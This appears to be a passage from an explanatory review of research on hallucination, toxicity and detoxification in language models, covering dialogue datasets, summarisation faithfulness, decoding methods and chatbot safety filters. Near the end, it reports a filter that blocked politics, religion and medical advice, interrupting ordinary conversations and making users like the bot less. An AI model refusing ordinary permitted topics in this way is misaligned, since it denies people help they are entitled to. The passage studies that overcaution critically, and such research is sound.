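In grounded dialogue datasets, many human replies also contain material that their source text does not support. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined three datasets in which pairs of people chatted about a topic and each reply was supposed to draw on a supplied snippet of text. Two linguists read 200 replies from each dataset and judged whether the snippet supported them. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 19.7 per cent of the human replies were wholly unsupported and 42.3 per cent were partly unsupported, a total of 62 per cent. The totals for CMU-DoG and TopicalChat were 66.5 and 63.9 per cent.

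Crowdworkers then labelled 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and found that 74.4 per cent went beyond the snippet, a higher share than the linguists had found. The crowdworkers agreed with one another less often than the linguists did, so the exact rate is uncertain, but both groups found that it was a clear majority.

Most of the unsupported replies expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences. Suppose one speaker mentions that she has just bought a dachshund, and the snippet is about how people bred them to hunt badgers. The other speaker might reply, "How lovely! I had one as a child. They were bred to hunt badgers." Only the last sentence comes from the snippet, but the reply is friendly and may be entirely true. The crowdworkers who wrote these dialogues had little incentive to stick to the snippet, and some ignored it or made up a persona. A model trained on such replies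 may also generate text about having had a dog as a child, which would be false as well as unsupported.

Dziri and colleagues trained three models on each dataset and had the same linguists judge 200 replies from each model. The table gives the results for Wizard of Wikipedia. Dziri and colleagues call a reply uncooperative if the snippet supports it but it does not fit the conversation. The remaining replies were generic, such as "Sounds good".

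| Source of replies | Wholly or partly unsupported | Supported and cooperative | Supported but uncooperative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

GPT-2's rate was well above the human rate. The rate for DoHA, which processes the snippet and the conversation separately, was only slightly above the human rate, and with 200 replies per sample that difference could be due to chance.

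CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with control signals added to steer it away from subjective statements and towards the snippet. Compared with GPT-2, its share of unsupported replies was 45 percentage points lower, but its share of uncooperative replies was 38 points higher, and its share of replies that were both supported and cooperative was only 8 points higher. Most of the uncooperative replies copied much or all of the snippet, whatever the other speaker had said. Summarisers can also become more faithful by copying the source document.

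A count of unsupported replies alone would make CTRL look far better on one dataset than the people whose conversations it learned from. On the other two datasets, 67.0 and 65.2 per cent of its replies were unsupported, about the same as the human rates, and 17.0 and 20.7 per cent were uncooperative. Faithful replies need not be dull, since people were both faithful and cooperative more often than CTRL was.

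The study also does not establish how much of the models' behaviour came from the dialogue data. People and models had the same fault, but GPT-2 had it more often than its training examples did, while CTRL, trained on the same examples, had it less often. Dziri and colleagues suggest several other contributors but did not test them, including patterns learned from internet text in pretraining and decoding methods that do not always choose the most likely reply. To show that the human replies caused the fault, they would have had to train the same model on cleaner replies and compare the results.

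### Toxic text and ordinary prompts

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) audited two collections of web pages for toxic language: OpenAI's training text for GPT-2 and a public imitation of it. Both consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Each held about 8 million documents, too many for people to read, so a commercial classifier called Perspective API scored them. It rated 4.3 per cent of OpenAI's collection and 2.1 per cent of the imitation as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. OpenAI's collection had the higher rate even though the company had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities.

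At least 3 per cent of the documents in the public collection had been linked in communities that Reddit later banned or restricted. The classifier also rated a larger share of articles as toxic on less reliable news sites. Removing unreliable sites from training text might therefore reduce both false and toxic material.

These labels came from a classifier, and people checked only small samples of them. Three of the researchers read 100 of the web documents and agreed with the classifier on 88 per cent. Agreement was 80 per cent for 100 texts written by GPT-2. Classifiers of this type tend to overrate the toxicity of African American English and of sentences that mention minority groups. Gehman and colleagues warn that using one to clean training text could remove writing by African American authors and make models work less well for non-white users.

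To measure how easily models produced toxic text, Gehman and colleagues split 100,000 sentences from the public collection in half, gave the first halves to several models as prompts, and generated 25 continuations of each. Depending on the model, between 44 and 60 per cent of the prompts that the classifier rated as non-toxic led to at least one toxic continuation, with GPT-2 at 48 per cent. If every one of these prompts carried the same risk, about 2.6 per cent of GPT-2's individual continuations of them would be toxic.

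Many of these harmless-looking prompts were not typical. Gehman and colleagues deliberately chose sentences so that half were toxic, but fewer than 22,000 of the first halves were toxic on their own. At least a third of the non-toxic prompts therefore came from toxic sentences, and some may have made an insult a likely continuation. The tests also used models from 2020 or earlier that only continue text, so the rates do not apply to current chatbots, which receive further training to avoid toxic output.

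To test the effect of the training text, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on web documents. The share of non-toxic prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation fell from 48 to 23 per cent after training on non-toxic documents and rose to 77 per cent after training on toxic ones. Both versions started from the same model, so the difference shows that toxic training text causes toxic output, which the audit alone could not establish. The version trained on non-toxic documents still produced toxic text fairly often, and Gehman and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised toxic material from its original training.

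### Harder judgements about newer summaries

Current chat models can summarise a document on request, without fine-tuning on a dataset such as XSum, so XSum's pairing of articles with their introductions cannot fully explain the errors that annotators still find. Many of these errors are also harder to classify. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 660 summaries of 66 passages by ten models. Most came from an automated hallucination leaderboard's data and were summaries on which error-detection programs had disagreed. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists, marked unsupported parts of the summaries as "unwanted", "benign" (supported by common knowledge or reasoning, and acceptable to a reader) or "questionable" (open to dispute).

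GPT-4o had the lowest rate of unwanted hallucinations, which appeared in 39 per cent of its summaries, and Command-R had the highest, at 74 per cent. These rates are a poor guide to everyday summarising because Bao and colleagues chose difficult cases, including some passages written to trick models. Unsurprisingly, given that difficulty, most detection programs did little better than chance on them.

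The ranking also depended on whether benign additions counted as errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but tied for seventh when all three labels did. Each model's rate is based on only about 60 summaries, so small differences in rank mean little. Even the specialists found the boundary difficult to draw. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.75 when they separated supported summaries from unwanted hallucinations, but only 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category and benign additions counted as acceptable. Before they discussed their disagreements, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

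Recent models still make the older kinds of errors. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes one summary by a recent model that named Claude as the model closest to human writing, when the source had named GPT. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 clinical trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six aspects of faithfulness. Unsupported claims were the biggest weakness, and the three models had broadly similar scores.

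### Scientific findings that grow in the summary

A summary can also mislead by dropping the limits on a finding, even if it adds no new facts. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research papers or abstracts. It looked for three changes: from a specific group to a whole category, from the past tense to the present, and from a description to a recommendation.

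In one example, an abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. It omitted the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and added a general claim about safety.

Peters and Chin-Yee also varied the instructions. One prompt asked only for a summary, while another told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained one of the three kinds of broad conclusion. Only 20 of the original abstracts did.

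| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall. Only the prompt changed, so this is evidence that the wording caused the increase, though Peters and Chin-Yee tried just one such wording. They compare the effect to people thinking of a pink elephant when they try not to, but say this explanation is untested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, however, had fewer broad conclusions with the accuracy prompt. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 also cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent.

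Human experts did better on the same kind of task. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of 100 full medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which specialists write for other doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. Press releases might have been a less demanding comparison, because press offices have more reason to exaggerate.

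Peters and Chin-Yee report eight results for older models, and in all eight the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that switched from the past tense to the present. The overall count may therefore largely reflect verb tense, and writing that surgery "is" rather than "was" associated with less cancer is a much smaller fault than leaving out a dose. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not check whether the broader claims were true, so their study measures faithfulness, not factuality.

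Several of the newer models broadened findings more often than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that preference training is the cause, because raters may favour confident, broad answers over careful ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers another possible explanation. In its surveys, models rated scientific conclusions and unqualified general statements more highly than either laypeople or scientists did. Both explanations fit the counts, but neither study tested whether changing a model's training made its summaries more careful.

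The source text may also overstate findings. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used a language model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. If those ratings are right, even a faithful summary of an abstract can overstate what the researchers found.

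## Experiments on keeping to the source

Many experiments on summarising concern copying, which is the easiest way to be faithful to a source. A sentence copied whole from a document agrees with it even if the model has processed the document badly, and copying doesn't require a fact-checking program or better training data.

### What copying costs

Sentences in an article often contain details that a summary has no room for. A copied sentence can also be hard to follow out of context, for instance if it begins with "He" and the name was in the sentence before. Some points are spread across several sentences. For example, if an article gives last year's sales in one paragraph and this year's in another, a summary has to combine the two to report the rise.

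Combining copied pieces is riskier than copying whole sentences. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives an example from an article about the world's oldest person. One sentence said she had died a few weeks after her 117th birthday, and the next gave her date of birth, 5 March 1898. Using only words from the article, a summariser joined the start of the first sentence to the date in the second and wrongly reported that she had died on 5 March 1898.

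In grounded dialogue, the reply also has to fit the question. The CTRL model often failed at this because it repeated its snippet whatever the other speaker had said. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation*, point out that the supplied text may be off topic or contain extra material that misleads the model. They calculate the probabilities for each word twice, once with the full conversation and once with little more than the latest question. They then subtract part of the second set from the first, which lowers the score of a word that is likely only because the supplied text contains it. The part they subtract shrinks by 70 per cent with each new word. They report fewer hallucinations in Chinese conversations about films, music and travel, without a significant loss in dialogue quality.

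### More rewording, more errors

Durmus and colleagues compared summarisers trained on two news datasets, XSum and CNN/DM. XSum uses one-sentence introductions from the BBC as summaries, while CNN/DM pairs articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with bullet-point highlights. How much a model copied depended largely on its training data. A model called PGC, trained on CNN/DM, took about 70 per cent of its sentences straight from the article, either whole or as one unbroken piece. The same design trained on XSum never did so, and 91 per cent of its three-word sequences were new, compared with 7 per cent on CNN/DM.

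Annotators then judged 200 sentences from each model. Durmus and colleagues had removed exact copies and unbroken extracts, so the test covered only sentences that the model had edited. On average, 70 per cent of annotators judged a PGC sentence faithful when the model had trained on CNN/DM, but only 40 per cent when it had trained on XSum. For BERTSUM, which started from pretrained weights, the figure fell from 95 to 61 per cent.

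Rewording may not explain the whole drop, because most XSum training summaries contain unsupported details and could have taught the models to add their own. A better model could also reword more and still make fewer errors. On CNN/DM, the BERTSUM sentences that annotators judged contained about three times as many new word sequences as PGC's, yet the annotators found them far more faithful.

### One model at several levels of rewording

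To separate rewording from the choice of model and data, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, took trained models and changed only the decoding. They multiplied the probability of each possible summary by a discount for every fragment it copied:

discount = 2^(−n²/h²)

Here n is the number of words in the fragment and h is a setting the researchers choose. With h at 4, copying four words in a row halves a summary's score and copying eight divides it by 16. Two separate four-word fragments only divide it by 4, so the rule mainly discourages long copied passages. Inverting the discount rewards copying instead.

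Dreyer and colleagues applied 17 settings across four versions of BART and collected 600 summaries for each setting, or 10,200 in all. Three annotators judged one randomly chosen sentence from every summary against the article. The paper calls the result "factuality", but it measures faithfulness. The abstractiveness score runs from 0 for pure copying to 100 and combines several measures of overlap with the article. The table gives some of the results.

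| Training data | Decoding | Abstractiveness | Judged faithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN/DM | Copying rewarded | 9.7 | 94.8% |
| CNN/DM | Unchanged | 17.6 | 91.2% |
| CNN/DM | Mild penalty on copying | 43.5 | 87.0% |
| CNN/DM | Strong penalty on copying | 70.8 | 76.7% |
| XSum | Copying strongly rewarded | 55.8 | 53.7% |
| XSum | Unchanged | 80.8 | 45.3% |
| XSum | Strong penalty on copying | 88.3 | 40.7% |

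Faithfulness fell as rewording increased, but not at a constant rate. For the CNN/DM model, the mild penalty raised abstractiveness by 26 points and lowered faithfulness by 4. The strong penalty raised abstractiveness by another 27 points and lowered faithfulness by another 10. When people separately compared summaries for informativeness and coherence, they preferred the mildly penalised ones to the usual ones for CNN/DM, but preferred the usual ones for XSum. Some of the CNN/DM model's copying therefore made its summaries worse to read.

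One article reported that a panda cub at the National Zoo in Washington made its debut on a Wednesday, in a five-minute live stream. Two moderately reworded summaries got this right. The most heavily reworded one described the debut as a birth that lasted five minutes.

The training data mattered even at equal abstractiveness. Dreyer and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's results and read off its faithfulness at an abstractiveness of 50. The CNN/DM model reached 84.4 per cent and the XSum model 56.7 per cent, although the XSum figure is extrapolated slightly beyond the settings they tested. Two other versions of BART were trained on the same collection of news stories, one on the first 800 words of each set of articles and the other on the first 500. They scored 68.9 and 64.4 per cent. The 500-word limit removed more of the material that the human-written summaries relied on,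 so Dreyer and colleagues concluded that the second model had learned to hallucinate more.

Models with the same training data could differ just as widely. On CNN/DM, BART and an older system called BottomUp had almost identical abstractiveness scores of about 17, but annotators judged 91 per cent of BART's sentences faithful and only 67 per cent of BottomUp's. Each model whose abstractiveness was varied became less faithful as it became more abstractive, but faithfulness at a given level of abstractiveness differed greatly between models.

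### A control curve for new methods

These results mean that if a new method makes summaries more faithful but also makes the model copy more, the copying alone might account for the gain. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) designed a test for this in *Faithful or Extractive?*. They sorted training examples into four groups by the share of words in each summary that also appeared in its article, then trained one copy of BART on each group, with nothing added to improve faithfulness. The four models copied to different degrees, and their results formed a control curve, which shows how much faithfulness a summariser can gain just by copying more.

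On Gigaword, a dataset in which the model writes a headline from an article's first sentence, the four models took 50, 61, 74 and 87 per cent of their words from the source. Their faithfulness scores, averaged over three annotators and 200 articles, were 72, 80, 87 and 89 per cent. A method makes real progress only if its faithfulness score is above the curve through these four results at its own level of copying.

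Ladhak and colleagues tested two published methods. Loss Truncation ignores training examples that the model predicts very poorly, since many of these contain unsupported details. The other uses a checker called DAE to find unsupported words in the training summaries and leaves those words out of training. The values in the table's last column come from straight lines drawn between neighbouring points on the control curve.

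| System (Gigaword) | Words taken from source | Judged faithful | Control curve at that level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary BART | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Training with DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Both published methods did better than ordinary BART, the comparison researchers usually report, but neither beat the curve. On a second dataset, from the how-to site Wikihow, the DAE method was above the curve and Loss Truncation was again below it. With 200 articles per system, a gap of a point or so could be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that neither method consistently improved on extra copying.

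The fourth system in the table did beat the curve on both datasets. It takes one summary from each of the four control models and uses a classifier to estimate whether each is faithful. Among those that pass a threshold, it selects the one that copies least. Given an article telling patients with bowel disease to drink water, eat watery foods and sometimes take electrolyte drinks, ordinary BART wrote "Drink plenty of water to stay hydrated". The selector chose a version that replaced "water" with "fluids", a new word that arguably summarises the advice better.

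Ladhak and colleagues also tried replacing the classifier with the annotators' judgements. This raised faithfulness to 98 per cent, with only 64 per cent of words taken from the source. The faithfulness figure is inflated, because they used the same judgements to select the summaries and to score them. Still, for nearly every article at least one of the four models had written a summary that annotators accepted as faithful, so much of the remaining difficulty was in identifying that summary.

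### Looking ahead before choosing a word

The selector has to wait for finished summaries. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, moved the check into the writing itself. Their starting point was beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial summaries going at once and drops the least probable. Before settling on a word, their version drafts the rest of the summary and scores the complete draft against the article:

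score of a word = log P(summary so far, including the word) + w × faithfulness of the completed draft

The weight w sets how much the check counts. In their example, "World" is the most likely next word but leads to an unfaithful summary, while the less likely "British" leads to a faithful one. Ordinary decoding would pick "World" because it uses only the probabilities up to that point.

On 200 XSum articles, annotators found no factual error in 43.5 per cent of the beam-search summaries and 56.5 per cent of the look-ahead summaries, a relative rise of 29.89 per cent. Abstractiveness fell by 7.27 per cent. Annotators also rated the look-ahead summaries the most informative of five sets. CNN/DM left little room for improvement because 98 per cent of the beam-search summaries were already free of errors.

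Wan and colleagues stress that the relative gain was four times the relative loss, but the two percentages measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show whether the method beat a control curve. Dreyer and colleagues used the same XSum model and provide a better comparison. When they simply rewarded copying, abstractiveness fell by 7.8 per cent and faithfulness rose from 45.3 to 51.7 per cent. Copying alone might explain about half of the 13-point gain from looking ahead. This is only a rough estimate, because the studies used different samples and rating scales, but it suggests looking ahead did shift the curve.

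The main drawback of look-ahead was that it was slow, taking 3 seconds per summary compared with 0.39 seconds for greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. To shorten this time, Wan and colleagues trained a second model on summaries produced by the slow method. The second model took only 0.49 seconds and kept part of the improvement on most of the automatic faithfulness measures.

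### Copying in current models

Chat models can reword a text on request, so the experiments with BART may not apply well to them. Recent studies suggest that these models still copy more than people do. *Not too long do read* (2025), a study of very short summaries of scientific papers, found that human researchers used more words and phrases from outside the abstract than any of the language models it tested.

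Rewording does not necessarily make human summaries less faithful. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, annotators rated one human summary and five model summaries of each text on scales from 1 to 5. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, though GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. If people both reword more than current models and stay closer to the facts of the source, the models have not reached a general limit on combining the two. This inference is tentative because the findings on rewording and faithfulness come from different texts.

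Decoding methods still trade abstractiveness for faithfulness. *BLooP* (2026) describes a method that steers a model towards word pairs found in the source. Human evaluators rated the resulting summaries more faithful and no less readable. The paper calls the loss of abstractiveness modest, but on CNN/DM, Llama used 4.0 per cent of the reference summaries' new words (those not in the source) without the method and only 2.0 per cent with it. With or without the method, nearly all of the new words Llama used were absent from the references. Readers may not miss the new words that were lost, but the gain in faithfulness could still come partly from copying.

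Asking a model to reason before it summarises can lower its faithfulness score. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on eight datasets. Its summaries averaged 72.2 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness, with a plain request and 60.9 with step-by-step reasoning. On a second measure, SummaC, the difference was only about one point. Ladhak and colleagues had found that models that copied more scored higher on several older automatic measures. If the same is true of these two measures, part of the drop could come from freer wording rather than more mistakes.

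Experiments also need to control for length, because a short summary has fewer opportunities for error. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), a length limit cut Llama-70B's unfaithfulness rate from 9.0 to 5.6 per cent, but Jais-70B's rose from 15.7 to 18.2 per cent. Under the limit, ALLaM had a rate of 1.0 per cent and still preserved about 80 per cent of the source's claims. A direct test of the old trade-off would have one current model summarise the same source at several levels of rewording, with length held constant, and have people judge the results.

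### Variety at the price of facts

Random sampling causes errors in both tasks. Always choosing the most likely word tends to produce dull and repetitive text, so many systems use nucleus sampling instead. This method keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a chosen total p, then draws one at random.

The randomness of nucleus sampling does little harm where several words would fit, but a date or a name usually has only one right answer. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70 per cent to the correct year of someone's birth and 20 per cent to the year after. With p at 0.9, nucleus sampling keeps both years and picks the wrong one two times in nine. If a text contained ten such facts, all ten would be right only about 8 per cent of the time, whereas greedy decoding would make no mistakes.

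In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) measured how the decoding method affects factuality. They had pretrained models continue thousands of prompts and counted the names and other specific items, such as dates, that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. This test is strict, since a true detail missing from the article counts as an error. For their largest model, with 530 billion weights, the error rate was 20.9 per cent with greedy decoding and 33.3 per cent with nucleus sampling. But the diversity score, based on the number of different four-word sequences in ten continuations of the same prompt, was 0.08 for greedy decoding and 0.90 for nucleus sampling.

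Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does most harm late in a sentence. Almost anything can follow a full stop, but after "Samuel Witwer's father is", few continuations are true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers p as the sentence goes on:

p at word t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

With p and λ (lambda) both at 0.9, the total is 0.9 for the first word, 0.81 for the second and about 0.59 for the fifth. The floor ω (omega) keeps the total from falling so low that the method becomes greedy decoding, and the total resets to 0.9 at the start of each sentence. The table gives results for a smaller model with 1.3 billion weights.

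| Method | Error rate | Diversity | Repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Factual-nucleus, floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Factual-nucleus, floor of 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |

The rows still form a trade-off curve, but a better one than ordinary nucleus sampling gives. Lee and colleagues also ran ordinary nucleus sampling with p as low as 0.3, and at equal diversity it always made more errors than their method.

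Changing the training shifted the curve much further. Lee and colleagues trained the smaller model on Wikipedia with the page title in front of every sentence, so that "He served as a senator" was attached to a name. They also had it learn only from the second half of each sentence, where most of the facts are. With ordinary nucleus sampling, its error rate fell from 52.4 to 31.6 per cent, while diversity dropped only from 0.88 to 0.81. The retrained model was both more accurate and far more varied than the original with greedy decoding. Training on Wikipedia without these changes made almost no difference.

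Sampling also makes summaries less accurate. On the 200 XSum articles that Wan and colleagues used, 45 per cent of greedy summaries had no factual error, compared with 32 per cent of those from nucleus sampling. On CNN/DM the figures were 92.5 and 81.5 per cent. A summariser seldom needs many different summaries of one document, so it loses little by giving up variety. Variety is more useful in a chatbot, and *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) addresses its conflict with accuracy by comparing a model's word probabilities with and without the supplied text.

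### Continuing one's own mistakes

Exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use, also affects both tasks. During pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, a model predicts each word from the correct text before it. In use, it predicts from its own earlier output, including any mistakes, and it has had little training in doing so.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, give an example from GPT-2 with greedy decoding. The prompt, from an article about the American Civil War, says that a man tried to get through a blockade on 23 December but found it impossible, because the Union controlled every channel from Savannah, "aided". The original continues with the Union's occupation of a nearby island. GPT-2 went wrong in three steps:

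1. It continued "aided" with "by the British", which is false.
2. With the British now in the text, its next full sentence had the British and the Americans breaking the blockade on 23 December, which contradicts the prompt.
3. With that sentence in the text, it wrote the same sentence again, and then again.

This is the pattern that exposure bias predicts, but only a rerun with the first error corrected could prove that that error caused the others. The panda summary may be a shorter example, since the debut first became a birth, and then the five-minute video became a five-minute birth. A chatbot's earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so a mistake can carry over from one turn to the next.

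The theory limits how fast such errors can grow. If a model's average error per word is ε (epsilon) when the text so far is correct, its total error over T words is between T × ε, if mistakes never lead to others, and T² × ε, in the worst case. Doubling the length doubles the first figure but quadruples the second. Arora and colleagues tested this with a small GPT-2 model on 20,000 prompts from Wikipedia articles, using a version fine-tuned on those articles as the standard of correct prediction. The total error grew almost as fast as the square of the length.

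They also calculated how far each decoding method exceeded the lower limit. The excess was 61 per cent for greedy decoding and 70 per cent for beam search, compared with 49 per cent for nucleus sampling and 39 per cent for plain random sampling. By this measure randomness helps, whereas it did harm in the experiments by Lee and colleagues.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different errors. Lee and colleagues counted wrong names and dates, and a text that repeats one true sentence forever contains very few. Arora and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions drifted from those of the reference model, and they suggest that some randomness prevents such loops. Beam search may have done so well for Wan and colleagues and so badly here because a summary is short and its document stays in the prompt, while long, open-ended replies have less to constrain them.

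Researchers still dispute how much exposure bias matters in practice. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work in which models recovered from their own errors, and their error measure does not count false statements directly. Arora's later thesis, *Beyond Maximum-Likelihood Training* (2024), proposes decoding greedily most of the time and sampling only when the model's uncertainty rises above the range it shows on human text. The thesis reports that this produced more fluent and relevant text than other decoding methods, so avoiding loops may need much less randomness than most systems use.

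## Experiments on making models safer

Early experiments on safer text generation dealt mostly with toxic language. Developers can filter it out of the training text, so the model learns less of it, or out of the output, so fewer users see it. Gehman and colleagues showed that training GPT-2 further on non-toxic web pages halved the share of harmless prompts that led to a toxic continuation. Later studies measured the drawbacks of such filtering.

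### Filtering out toxic text

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered a large collection of web pages with Perspective API, the same toxicity classifier that Gehman and colleagues used. Their strictest filter kept 22 per cent of the documents. They trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on the pages that remained. To filter the output, they had the model write up to four continuations of a prompt and scored them with a second classifier. They used the first continuation rated as clean, or the least toxic if none passed.

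The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, according to Perspective API.

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest training filter | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| Both filters | 1% | 8% |

At such low rates, the classifier's own mistakes start to matter. Annotators read the continuations that still scored as very toxic after strong filtering and judged most of them harmless. Of the texts from the most strictly filtered model that the classifier rated as toxic, 30.2 per cent contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might therefore remove mentions of gay people instead of insults.

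The filtered model also became worse at predicting text. Researchers measure this with the loss, the average of −log P over the words that actually come next, so a higher loss means worse predictions. The strictest training filter raised the loss to about that of an unfiltered model a third of the size. Part of that rise was intended, because a model that has seen few insults should predict them badly. The loss rose by 34 per cent on the most toxic documents, but also by 7 per cent on the least toxic. Annotators noticed little difference in how grammatical or understandable the model's writing was.

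### Damage to minority dialects

Filtering raised the loss unevenly. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, but the filtered versions did worse on the sentences about women. Filtering also worsened predictions of tweets in African American English more than tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern in GPT-2. They measured perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. One technique they tested, PPLM, adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes to steer it away from text that a classifier would call toxic. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but by 4.3 on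 harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

Stronger detoxification widened the gap between the dialects. Another technique, GeDi, combines GPT-2's word probabilities with those of a smaller model and has a setting for how strongly it steers the output. Without GeDi, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English. At the strongest setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high.

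Crowdworkers then compared continuations by the detoxified models with those by ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified models were less toxic, but their writing was generally worse, especially after prompts in African American English, when all of them tended to change the subject.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the damage to the labelled comments from which toxicity classifiers learn. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often misjudge it as toxic. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words for those minorities often appear in toxic text. A classifier trained on these comments learns the same bias and passes it on to every method that relies on it. Their example is Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

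If the labels are the cause, better labels should reduce the damage. Welbl and colleagues call the trade-off "not necessarily unavoidable" for this reason, but neither group had an unbiased classifier to test the idea.

A test would also need a better measure than the loss, because a filter could discard almost all texts about a topic and hardly change the loss. Suppose an output filter discards 99 of every 100 texts about female actors. Each such text becomes at most 100 times less likely, which raises the loss per word by at most ln(100)/n for a text of n words. For a text of 100 words, that is about 0.05, less than a third of what the strictest training filter added on the least toxic documents.

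Side effects also vary between methods. In *UniDetox* (2025), a safety instruction in the prompt did little to detoxify one newer model and failed on two others, yet it made their output much less varied. Training on a small set of artificial "detoxifying" text worked best on all three.

### Safe replies built into a chatbot

Filtering the training data creates a further problem for chatbots, because users will still send them hostile messages. A chatbot trained without such messages has not learned how to answer them, so it may copy an insult or agree with it. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which chatbots were three times as likely to agree with toxic statements as with safe ones.

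In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) kept hostile messages in the training data. Wherever a classifier flagged a message or its reply, they replaced the reply with a change of subject, such as a suggestion to talk about paddleboarding. Their chatbot, a version of BlenderBot, learned to change the subject without needing the classifier during conversations. This is useful when a company releases a model openly, because anyone who downloads the model can remove a separate filter.

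Crowdworkers judged the safety of replies in 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a bot. Other crowdworkers read pairs of ordinary conversations and chose the bot they would rather talk to. In the table's last column, 50 per cent means they chose the new version as often as the original.

| Version | Judged safe | Preferred to the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 55.0% | – |
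| Built-in changes of subject | 75.6% | 46% |
| Same classifier as a separate filter | 87.2% | 45% |
| Filter trained on provoked conversations | 94.4% | 47% |
| Filter for sensitive topics only | 73.3% | 37% |

Training the bot to give safe replies made it safer, but using the same classifier as a separate filter worked better. The best filter was trained on conversations collected in the same way as the test conversations, so its score may be too high. The crowdworkers' preferences give little sign that the safety measures made conversation worse, as only the result for the sensitive-topics filter differed significantly from an even split.

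The wording of the safe reply mattered too. When the bot learned to give a bland apology instead of changing the subject, only 40 per cent preferred it to the original, a significant drop.

The sensitive-topics filter blocked subjects such as politics, religion and medical advice. It interrupted 8 per cent of replies in ordinary conversations, compared with 0.3 per cent for the best safety filter, which may be why people liked the bot less with this filter. But when Xu, Ju and colleagues combined it with the filter in the table's third row, the two together interrupted replies just as often, and people liked the bot as much as the original. The researchers could not explain this result.

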